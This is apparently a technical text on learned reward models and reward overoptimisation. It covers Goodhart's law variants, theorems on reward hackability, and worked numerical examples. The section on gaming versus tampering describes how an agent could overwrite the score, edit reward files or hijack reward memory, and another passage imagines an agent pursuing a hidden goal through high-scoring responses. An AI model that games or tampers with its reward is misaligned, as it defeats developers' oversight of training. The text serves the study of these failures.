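The agents described so far had to do something before the reward model scored it. A model-based algorithm learns a dynamics model, which predicts how the environment will respond to an action. A planner can use it to simulate many sequences of actions and choose the one with the highest predicted reward. The reward model therefore scores simulated states that nobody has judged, some of which could never occur.

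*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates the problem with a simple video game called Shooter. The agent loses 1 point for firing a bullet, gains 20 for hitting a target in the middle, and gains 10 for hitting it elsewhere. A hit produces an explosion, so a reward model can learn to associate explosions with points. The dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of the current one. If the patch is too small to include the bullet just below a target, the dynamics model predicts a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game.

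No amount of data from the real game determines what score this image should get. A hand-written reward function that checks for correct explosions is right on every real screen, but it gives this image 0. That score is useless to the planner because successful shots then appear to earn nothing. A score of 20 would be more helpful, since the malformed explosion represents a hit in the middle.

Talvitie makes this precise by running the same actions in the real environment and in the dynamics model. If s is the real state at step t, z the imagined one and a the action, the average error in the value that the planner assigns to an action is at most

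Σ γ^(t−1) × average of |R(s, a) − R̂(z, a)|

where the sum runs over the steps of the simulation, R is the true reward, R̂ is the predicted reward, and γ is the discount that gives later rewards less weight. The formula doesn't require the imagined state to be correct. It requires only that the imagined state receive the score that the real one would have earned. The proof assumes that the environment contains no randomness and that the simulated actions don't depend on the state, as when the planner picks them at random.

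The formula also suggests training the reward model by labeling each imagined state with the real reward from the same step. Talvitie tested this in Shooter with patches too small for accurate prediction. The planner failed with the hand-written reward function and did poorly with a reward model trained only on real states, even though its dynamics model had been adapted to make long simulations more stable. When the reward model was also trained on imagined states, the planner performed about as well as one that could predict the game perfectly.

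Shooter provides the true reward for every real step, so the labels are easy to get. With human comparisons, people would have to provide them. The method also makes the reward model less independent of the rest of the system. The right score for a malformed explosion depends on the flaw in the dynamics model that produced it, so an agent with a different dynamics model may need a different reward model.

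Leike and colleagues see advantages in planning. An agent could discover a disastrous outcome in simulation and avoid it, or ask its user about outcomes that haven't happened yet. Both uses require a reward model that is accurate for states the agent has never visited. The model may be inaccurate there because many neural networks are built from piecewise-linear functions. Far from the training data, their outputs continue in a straight line, so the predicted reward for an extreme input can be arbitrarily high or low.

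Continuing feedback, which protected the Atari agents, is also less dependable here because it responds only to outcomes that have already occurred. A planner can find a high-scoring plan without trying it, and if the first attempt does lasting damage, correcting the reward model afterwards won't undo that damage.

### Accurate rewards that train slowly

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still be a bad choice for a particular policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with two quantities. Accuracy is the proportion of pairs of responses that the reward model puts in the right order. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are among the responses that the policy actually produces:

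variance = Σ π(y) (r(y) − J)²

where J is again the policy's average predicted reward. Accuracy can be the same for every policy, but the variance can't, because π is part of the formula.

Suppose a prompt has two good responses, one short and one long, and a reward model gives the long one a score of 1 and everything else 0. The simplest kind of policy has a separate adjustable parameter for each response. The gradient for a response's parameter is π(y)(r(y) − J), where π(y) is the probability of the response, r(y) is its reward, and J is the policy's average reward. If the policy already gives the long response half the time, the gradient for that response is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If it gives the long response once in a thousand times, the gradient is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001, and learning starts about 250 times more slowly. The variance of the reward equals the gradient in this example,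 so it also falls from 0.25 to about 0.001.

Another reward model might give the reward of 1 to the short response instead. That model would be better for a policy that often writes the short response and almost never writes the long one. Razin and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that different initial policies need different reward models.

They also prove a more general result for ordinary language-model policies. The time needed to raise the average predicted or true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time in their bound is ten times longer.

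Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. This happens if the model ranks responses correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the ones the policy is likely to produce. A reward model that misranks almost every pair of responses can still train a policy quickly if it scores one good response far above the rest. With 100 possible responses there are 4,950 pairs, and only 99 of them include that response, so the model's accuracy could be as low as 2%. The proofs that compare reward models use the simple policies from the example, and all the proofs assume exact gradients, which real training can only estimate from samples.

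Razin and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using RLOO. A large reward model, called the gold reward model, stood in for the true reward. They used it to supply the preferences and measure the results. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public data set, and made a sixth by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. All the rewards were on a common scale, so the differences in variance don't just reflect larger numbers. The table shows four of the six reward models.

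| Source of the reward model's training pairs | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the policy | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold scores raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, a learned reward model also worked better than the original gold reward, which had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

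After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in gold reward. The correlation was −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation comes from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be both accurate and slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship varies with the models compared.

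Which of two reward models is more accurate can also depend on whose responses they score. In the table, the model trained only on the policy's responses is 66% accurate on the policy's responses and 63% accurate on UltraFeedback, while the model trained on none of the policy's responses is 59% and 76% accurate. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's responses trained the policy poorly, and the policy tended to exploit them.

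How well a reward model works also depends on the algorithm. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, not their spacing, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. The compressed gold scores would therefore be an excellent choice for best-of-n, even though they were a poor one for RLOO.

### Matching reward models to language models

Developers often choose a public reward model by its score on a benchmark, which measures accuracy on a fixed set of responses. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several language models from the Pythia and Llama families. The best reward model differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the lowest score gave rewards with the highest variance for every language model, and training with it raised the predicted reward the most. But because it was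 inaccurate, the gold reward didn't rise correspondingly.

The developers of the Qwen2.5 language models had a similar experience. Their *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) concludes that using a reward model with a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily produce a better language model after reinforcement learning.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that how well a reward model matches the policy can matter more than its score on the paper's new, harder benchmark. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies when used in PPO training. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Different starting models had the strongest effect, and even top-scoring reward models then often failed to improve the policy.

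Policies can also differ in how quickly they exploit the same reward model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained several Qwen2.5 policies on mathematical problems using one process reward model, which had itself been trained on labelled data. Training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations for a policy with 7 billion parameters, but only after several hundred for one with 1.5 billion. Two policies are too few to show that size was the cause.

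How long a policy trains can change which reward model is best. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that generate their judgements as text, and measures the resulting policies with an Elo-style rating from a gold judge. One policy learned from a reward model that had been specially trained to judge. Its rating peaked at 803, higher than any reached with an off-the-shelf version, but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the off-the-shelf version was at 542. In a separate test with reward models saved at different points in their training, the most accurate one didn't necessarily produce the best policy.

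One response to these mismatches is to connect the reward model to the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) attributes the mismatch to changes in the policy during training and differences between the underlying language models. It adds a small network that passes the policy's internal activations to the reward model, so that the scores can adapt as the policy changes. The reward model then needs a particular policy's activations as well as its responses, and a developer would have to refit the connecting network to use the reward model with a different language model.

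## How searching for high predicted reward finds the model's errors

A reward model can score nearly everything a policy produces correctly, and training against it can still ruin the policy. An example with invented numbers shows how little error is enough.

### One bad response in a thousand

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy almost always produces A, a mediocre answer, or B, a good one. It produces D, a bad answer, once in a thousand samples, and the reward model greatly overrates D.

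| Response | Reference probability | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.499 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.001 | 4 | −2 |

A developer now optimises against these scores, either by maximising predicted reward with a KL penalty or by best-of-n sampling. The exact solution under the KL penalty again weights each reference probability by e^(r/β), and best-of-n returns D whenever any of the n samples is D.

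| | A | B | D | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 0.376 | 0.619 | 0.006 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.262 | 0.710 | 0.029 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.514 | 0.416 | 2.18 | −0.32 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.000 | 0.984 | 0.016 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.000 | 0.368 | 0.632 | 2.90 | −0.90 |

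At first, average predicted reward and average true reward both rise, because probability moves from A to B and the reward model correctly scores B above A. Then true reward falls sharply while predicted reward rises faster than before. Optimising past the point where true reward starts to fall, while predicted reward is still rising, is called overoptimisation.

The collapse is sudden because D's probability relative to B's grows exponentially with 1/β. D scores 3 more than B, so optimisation multiplies their probability ratio by e^(3/β), which is 4.5 at β = 2, 20 at β = 1 and 403 at β = 0.5. B starts out 499 times as likely as D, so a factor of 20 leaves D rare, but 403 makes it almost as likely as B.

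*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior belief about which responses are good, and e^(r/β) is the evidence. Under the prior, D is almost certainly not worth producing. The reward model supplies strong evidence that it is, and a smaller β gives that evidence more weight. Because the evidence is false, the update wrongly raises D's probability even though it follows the rules of probability.

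### The same failure by different methods

Best-of-n also ends up with D, even though it involves no training. Any method that reliably finds high predicted reward will do so, because D has the highest predicted reward. All these methods take the reward model's numbers as given, which is why they can all use the model and why they all fail in this way. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of methods that select among sampled responses.

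The timing depends on the algorithm. Best-of-n reaches its highest true reward, 0.97, at n = 8, and falls below the reference policy only at n = 184. The KL-regularised policy's true reward peaks at about 0.65, when β is roughly 1.1. Under best-of-n, D's probability grows roughly in proportion to n, but under the KL-regularised policy it also depends on the size of D's score. If the reward model gave D a score of 1.5 instead of 4, best-of-n's selections would not change, but the policy with β = 0.5 would have a true reward of 0.87 instead of −0.32.

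This doesn't make best-of-n safer in general, since different scores would give a different comparison. In language model experiments for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to make it worse. The two methods looked much more alike at equal predicted reward.

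*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that real training only approximates the exact solution. Training also learns from samples. An algorithm that drew 500 responses from the reference policy would have a 61% chance of never sampling D, and it can't reinforce a response it hasn't sampled. But once D appears, its high score makes it more probable, so it appears more often and is reinforced each time. A policy can therefore seem fine for a long time and then get worse quickly.

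### What a test on ordinary responses would find

Before training, a developer might draw 100 responses from the reference policy and have people check the reward model's scores. There is a 90% chance that none of the 100 is D, in which case every score would be exactly right. Even with 1,000 responses, the chance of missing D is 37%.

Seeing D once or twice might not help much either, because most tests report averages. The reward model correctly ranks 99.6% of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy, and its scores have a correlation of 0.93 with the true reward. On responses drawn from the policy with β = 0.5, the same reward model ranks only 13% of pairs correctly, because most of the pairs include D.

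Raters, like testers, would rarely have seen D. If the developer had collected 1,000 comparisons of responses from the reference policy, only about two would have included D. Its score would then have depended largely on how the reward model generalised from A and B. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that superficial signs of quality dominate the scores of responses that appear in so few comparisons.

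A real prompt has an enormous number of rare responses, and a reward model will underrate some and overrate others. These errors don't cancel out, because optimisation steers the policy towards the overrated responses and away from the underrated ones, which become missed opportunities. Even if the errors averaged zero over all rare responses, the policy would end up producing mostly overrated ones.

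El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, raise another objection to tests on fixed data sets. A deployed algorithm can change the environment it is measured in, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes, and a data set collected beforehand doesn't include those changes.

### Four kinds of divergence

This kind of problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang credit to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Response length can illustrate all four, since reward models often learn to score longer answers higher.

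#### Regressional: selecting for noise

Suppose raters like thorough answers and the reward model judges thoroughness by length. An answer can be long because it is thorough or because it is wordy, and the longest answer in a batch is probably both. It will tend to be better than average, but by less than the reward model predicts.

Gao and colleagues give a formula for this. Let X be the true reward of a response and Z an error that is independent of it, both normally distributed, and let the predicted reward be their sum. Among responses with predicted reward x̂, the average true reward is

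E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where E is an average and Var a variance. The fraction at the end comes from a standard fact about normal distributions, that the best estimate of one quantity from another is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. The covariance of X with X + Z is just Var(X), because Z is independent of X, and the variance of X + Z is Var(X) + Var(Z).

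If the error has the same variance as the true reward, the fraction is ½. If both average zero, a response with a predicted reward of 3 then has an expected true reward of 1.5. If the error has four times the variance of the true reward, the fraction is 1/5 and the same response has an expected true reward of 0.6.

However large the error, the fraction stays above zero, so a higher predicted reward always means a higher expected true reward, and the regressional kind alone can't make true reward fall. For example, suppose we use best-of-n when true reward and error each have a variance of 1. The best of 16 responses has an average predicted reward of 2.50 and an average true reward of 1.25. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between predicted and true reward grows from 1.25 to 2.29, but true reward still rises, whereas in the example with A, B and D it fell from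 0.95 to −0.90. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall in their experiments, and they conclude that either the noise broke the formula's assumptions or another kind of divergence was at work.

*Goodhart Taxonomy*, the 2017 post in which Garrabrant first proposed the four kinds, concludes that someone who faces only regressional error should still choose the option with the highest score, but should expect its true value to be lower than that score. A second measure with independent errors gives an estimate of the option's value that isn't inflated by having picked the highest score.

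#### When the error is not ordinary noise

The formula depends on both of its assumptions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines errors with heavy tails, which means that extreme values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. If such an error is independent of a true reward with much lighter tails, the very highest predicted rewards come almost entirely from the error. The responses that earn them are no better than average, so hard enough selection brings the true reward back down to where it started, but no lower. In two open reward models, Kwa and colleagues found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

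They also think that real errors are probably not independent of the true reward, and this matters more for D. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the normal case to dependent errors. If a is the variance of the true reward, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them, the fraction becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With c = 0 this is the same fraction as before. They show that true reward keeps rising whatever the covariance, provided that true reward varies more than the error. Otherwise, the fraction can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so each extra point of predicted reward lowers true reward by a quarter of a point. A negative covariance means that the reward model overrates bad responses most, as it does with D, the worst response and the only one it gets wrong.

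#### Extremal: leaving the range where the pattern held

Suppose people have compared only answers of up to 200 words, and in that range longer answers are better. Let L be the length in hundreds of words, and let the true reward be L − L²/8. It peaks at 400 words and then declines, as padding outweighs substance. A reward model that learned the straight line 0.75L would be wrong by at most 0.125 on any answer in its training data. For a 1,000-word answer, it would predict 7.5, while the true reward would be −2.5.

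Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant model insufficiency, where the reward model leaves out a term that hardly mattered in the range people had judged. They also describe a change of regime, where the learned relationship is correct within that range but a different one applies outside it. For example, wind speed varies with height differently above the atmospheric boundary layer than within it.

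Extremal divergence can occur even when the measure correlates with the goal throughout. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example in which the two are positively correlated and every possible point lies inside a large circle centred on zero. Someone samples many points and keeps the one with the highest measure. At first, taking more samples finds points that are better on both. But the highest measure in the circle occurs where the goal is zero, so with enough samples the chosen point's goal value falls back towards zero, because the circle's boundary now determines the result and the correlation no longer helps.

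*Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. Gao and colleagues expect the extremal kind to be the main reason that true reward fell in their experiments. They also report that optimised policies in other experiments wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. D is also an example of the extremal kind, because it lies outside the range that the comparisons covered.

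#### Causal: changing the sign without changing the quality

Informativeness makes answers better and tends to make them longer, so length and quality are correlated. But a policy can also lengthen its answers by repeating the question and adding caveats, which raises the predicted reward without improving quality.

According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the causal kind disappears if one only samples answers and selects among them. The longest of 16 ordinary answers is probably long because it has more to say, so best-of-16 will usually pick an informative one. The exact KL-regularised policy also only reweights responses that the reference policy already gives, so the share of informative answers among those of the same length and score doesn't change. A trained neural network may instead learn to write more in general, which lengthens every answer whether or not there is more to say. Gao and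 colleagues treat the causal kind as a generalisation of the regressional one and would expect the two to look similar in their experiments.

#### Adversarial: another agent with its own goal

The last kind requires another party. Suppose a company publishes whichever submitted answer its reward model scores highest, and an advertiser finds out that the model gives longer answers higher scores. The advertiser submits long answers that promote a product. Length and advertising are now strongly correlated among the top-scoring answers, which they weren't before anyone knew how the company chose.

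Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the person doing the measuring creates the incentive. In their example, which they treat as a possible legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras. Reinforcement learning is similar because it also rewards an agent for a measured result. An agent that could pursue a separate goal, and produce high-scoring responses to serve it, would be a clear adversarial case. Gao and colleagues thought their own models weren't powerful enough to do this, and warned that their measurements might not apply to models that were.

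The four kinds overlap. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category may be too broad to be useful, and that it is defined by who is involved, while the regressional and extremal kinds are defined statistically. An adversary can also exploit the other kinds, for instance by steering towards extreme cases where the reward model is unreliable. For a developer, it is probably most useful to distinguish regressional error, where more optimisation still helps a little, from the other three kinds, where it may do harm.

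### Exploiting the reward model and tampering with it

A policy that produces D gains reward through a mistake in the reward model, even though every part of the system works as designed. Leike and colleagues call this "reward gaming". An agent could also gain reward by interfering with the process that computes the score, which they call "reward tampering".

They list four places where an agent might interfere: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observation that the model scores, the code that runs the model, and the computer memory that holds the reward. Their example is the game Super Mario World, where certain sequences of play make the console run arbitrary code, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. In 2018, they considered the known examples somewhat contrived. Wang and colleagues now connect tampering mainly with agents that write code or use software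 tools, because these agents can interfere with more than a model that only produces text.

In the running example, padding an answer exploits the reward model, while editing the file that stores the scores tampers with the process. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal examples include a similar case, in which a teacher raises students' grades by changing them in the record.

Exploitation and tampering have different remedies. A developer who discovers D can collect comparisons that include it and retrain the reward model. Leike and colleagues say that improving the reward model can solve exploitation in principle, but they call the uncertainty about whether this can be done in practice possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. Improving the reward model does not prevent tampering, because even a model that scored every response perfectly would be useless if the agent could overwrite its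 output. Preventing tampering requires securing the software, the hardware and the feedback.

### No intention to cheat

Neither method in the example needs an agent that knows what people want and chooses to get around it, although the words "gaming", "hacking" and "exploiting" all suggest one. Best-of-1,000 sorts responses by predicted reward and picks D because 4 is greater than 1. The KL-regularised policy comes from multiplying probabilities by e^(r/β). Neither calculation uses the true rewards, which are in the table only for the reader.

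If D's true reward were 4 instead of −2, every probability in the table would stay the same. D would then be an excellent answer that the reference policy hardly ever gave, and finding such answers is the purpose of the optimisation. Leike and colleagues make the same comparison with move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. A developer can't tell from the predicted rewards alone whether the policy has found an excellent answer or an error in the reward model.

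## What accuracy on the training data does and does not guarantee

In the example with responses A, B and D, the reward model ranks 99.6% of the reference policy's pairs correctly, yet optimising against it can push true reward below zero. The example's numbers are invented, but several theorems show when this can happen in general and what would rule it out. Regret, a common measure of the damage, is the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the policy that training produces.

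### Small errors on every policy

Accuracy does give a guarantee if it holds everywhere. Let J(π) be a policy's average true reward and Ĵ(π) its average predicted reward, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε for any policy. If π* has the highest true reward and π̂ the highest predicted reward, then

J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε

The first and last steps follow from the bound on the error, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher predicted reward than π̂. Regret is therefore at most 2ε, whichever algorithm finds π̂.

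Gleave (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, gives a related guarantee. His measure of the distance between two reward functions, called EPIC, ignores differences that don't change the objective. Reward functions that are close by this measure lead to policies with similar returns, even if the environment starts to respond differently to the agent's actions. Computing the distance requires choosing situations in which to compare the functions, so the guarantee still depends on where the reward model is accurate.

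Nobody can check every policy, and a developer usually knows only the reward model's average error on a data set. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of arguments about catastrophic risk, warns against treating a small error on tested examples as an upper bound on the error for every policy.

### Average error and coverage

Let q(y) be the probability of response y in the data. The average error is

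ε = Σ q(y) |r̂(y) − r(y)|

where r̂ is the predicted reward and r the true reward. No single term can exceed the whole sum, so the error on any one response is at most ε/q(y). If every response has a probability of at least q_min in the data, no score is wrong by more than ε/q_min, and the earlier argument limits regret to 2ε/q_min.

In the running example, the reward model's only mistake is overrating D by 6 points. Since D appears once in a thousand responses, the average error is only 0.006. The limit on regret is 2 × 0.006/0.001, or 12, which is useless because true rewards only range from −2 to 1. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.5, the average error would have to be 0.00025 or less.

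*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the data distribution is fixed and covers everything, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any level of error, however low, some data distributions allow a reward model to reach it and still produce high regret after optimisation. For example, if D appears only once in a million responses, the same mistake adds only 0.000006 to the average error, but a policy that maximises predicted reward still always gives D, with a regret of 3. Penalties for moving away from a reference policy don't remove the problem in general. The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training would produce a reward model with its errors in the worst possible place.

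The ratio π(y)/q(y) shows the role of coverage most clearly, because it measures how much more often a policy gives a response than that response appears in the data. A policy's average error is at most the largest such ratio times ε. With β = 1, the optimised policy gives D 29 times as often as the reference policy does, and its predicted reward exceeds its true reward by 29 × 0.006, or 0.17. With β = 0.5, the ratio is 416 and the gap is 2.5.

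No training set can cover every possible text response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 words, so any data set's distribution must give some of them a probability of about 10^−470 or less. A reward model has to generalise to nearly all possible responses.

A weaker kind of coverage can be enough if the reward is pessimistic, meaning that it is lower where the data leave more doubt. Zhu and colleagues (2023) showed that, under a coverage condition, a policy trained on a pessimistic reward succeeds where one trained on the ordinary fitted reward can fail (cited in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*). Suppose D's score is 4 give or take 5, while B's is 1 give or take 0.1. Their pessimistic scores are −1 and 0.9, so the policy chooses B. In this example the data need to cover B, the good response,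 well, but they can leave D's score uncertain.

### Why a perfect ranking is not enough

A developer might require only that an increase in predicted reward never lowers true reward, which is less demanding than requiring exact scores. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this. It calls two reward functions "hackable" relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Otherwise they are "unhackable", even if one function ranks two policies equally and the other doesn't.

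The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A predicted reward that gives the kitchen 0 but is correct for the other two rooms is unhackable if the robot simply picks which rooms to clean. Ignoring the kitchen changes the difference in reward between two choices by at most 1 point, which can turn a preference into a tie but never reverse it. If the predicted reward ignores the bedroom as well, it favours cleaning only the attic (true reward 1) over cleaning the other two rooms (true reward 2).

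Even the safer version fails once the robot can choose at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing earns an average of 0.5 under both the predicted and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns a predicted reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states and actions, where a policy may give its actions any probabilities. They prove that any two reward functions are then hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

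A language model normally assigns probabilities to its responses, so the result applies to it directly. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2 and predicted rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reward model ranks every pair correctly. A policy that always gives the middle response has a predicted reward of 1 and a true reward of 1.5. A policy that gives the best response 62.5% of the time and the worst one otherwise averages 1.25 on both rewards. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises predicted reward but lowers true reward.

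The same construction illustrates the proof. The middle response is worth as much as a 50/50 mixture of the best and worst responses under the predicted reward, but as much as a 75/25 mixture under the true reward. Any mixture between those two, such as 62.5/37.5, therefore ranks above the middle response by predicted reward and below it by true reward. Such reversals disappear only if each policy is worth the same mixture under both rewards, and then the two rewards rank all policies identically. This argument covers agents that choose one of two policies at the start and stick to it. For agents that make a new choice in each state, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state.

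With one prompt, the predicted reward ranks all policies the same way as the true reward only if it equals the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The reward model must therefore get the relative distances between scores exactly right, and these distances are the least reliable information that comparisons provide.

### Restricting the set of policies

Skalse and colleagues show that the result also holds for two narrower sets of policies that training could plausibly produce: those whose predicted reward is close to the maximum, and those that are nearly deterministic. It holds for any set with volume, which means that the set contains some policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any combination, while the policy stays in the set. The policies within a fixed KL divergence of a reference policy form such a set if the reference policy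 gives every response some probability. A KL limit can reduce the harm from an imperfect reward, but it doesn't make the reward unhackable.

By contrast, for any finite set of policies that don't all behave the same, and any true reward, there is a non-trivial reward that ranks the policies differently and is still unhackable. The proof gradually changes the true reward until the order of some pair of policies reverses. Just before the first reversal, there must be a tie. For example, if three fixed responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, lowering the last reward to 1 creates a tie without reversing any pair. Such a reward exists, but fitting a model to comparisons won't necessarily find it.

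*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, the reference policy and the optimised one. Its guarantee covers only the comparison between them, so it is much easier to satisfy, and a developer can use it to determine whether training made things worse overall.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts behaviour with low predicted and high true reward as evidence against the reward model, even if training would never produce that behaviour. For example, it hardly matters if a dishwashing robot's reward undervalues solving climate change, because the robot is unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. In the three-response example, a policy that always picks the highest predicted reward also gets the highest true reward, even though the rewards are hackable. *Correlated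 Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and proposes that a definition of reward hacking should require the true reward to fall below a threshold.

Skalse and colleagues still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. McKinney and colleagues hold a similar view: they doubt that a learned reward is really a reward function if it can't train a new agent.

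### A geometric account

Two rewards can agree closely on average and still disagree about the policy that optimisation reaches. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this by treating each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a finite environment, the points for all policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides whose corners are deterministic policies. Average reward is linear in the coordinates, so each reward function has a direction in which its average rises fastest, and the angle between two such directions measures how much the rewards disagree. The angle is zero only if the rewards rank all policies identically, which is the condition in the theorem on hackability.

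With one prompt and three responses, the polytope is a triangle. Suppose the predicted rewards are 0, 2 and 3 and the true rewards are 0, 3 and 2. Their directions in the plane of the triangle are 38° apart, so they mostly agree. A policy that starts with equal probabilities initially has an average reward of 1.67 under both. Moving it in the direction of predicted reward shifts probability from the first response to the other two, mainly the third.

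When the first response's probability reaches zero, the policy is on an edge of the triangle. It gives the second response 40% of the time and the third 60%, for a predicted reward of 2.6 and a true reward of 2.4. The policy can now increase predicted reward only by moving along the edge towards the third response, where predicted reward is 3 and true reward falls to 2. Inside the triangle, the directions that increase predicted and true reward were 38° apart, but along this edge they are exactly opposite.

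More generally, if the angle is less than 90°, true reward almost always rises at first. Once the policy reaches the boundary, it can only follow the part of the predicted reward's direction that lies along the boundary, which may lower true reward. Karwowski and colleagues derive an early-stopping rule from this geometry. Their account describes a finite environment and idealised optimisation, so a neural network trained on samples may take another path.

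### Unlimited predicted reward at almost no divergence

A KL penalty protects true reward only if large gains in predicted reward require large changes to the policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that this condition does not hold when the predicted reward has a heavy tail. A reward X is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(ax) P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive a.

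Suppose X has this property under the reference policy and a finite average. Then for any target, and any KL budget above zero, some policy exceeds the target within the budget. To construct it, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, leaving relative probabilities above and below the threshold as they were. The responses above the threshold all score more than t, so they contribute more than c to the average. The KL cost is roughly

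(c/t) ln((c/t) / P(X > t))

The logarithm grows more slowly than t when the tail is heavy, so a higher threshold makes the cost as small as desired. For example, suppose P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1, which gives an average of 1.5, and c = 10.

| Threshold t | Reference probability above t | New probability above t | Average predicted reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
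| 1,000 | 10^−9 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

In the last row, the policy has eleven times the reference policy's predicted reward but behaves differently in only one response out of 100,000. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity changes very little when the KL divergence is very small. So if the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors and the true reward has a light tail, the average true reward can hardly change. For a normal distribution, raising the average by 15 standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 15²/2, or 112.5 nats.

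Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though it means only that optimisation achieves nothing. The theorem doesn't mean that training will find such a policy. With a fixed β, they think it more likely that predicted reward and KL divergence will both keep growing. They see more danger when developers hold the divergence at a fixed value, because the policy can then make its exploits more extreme by letting the quality of its other responses decline.

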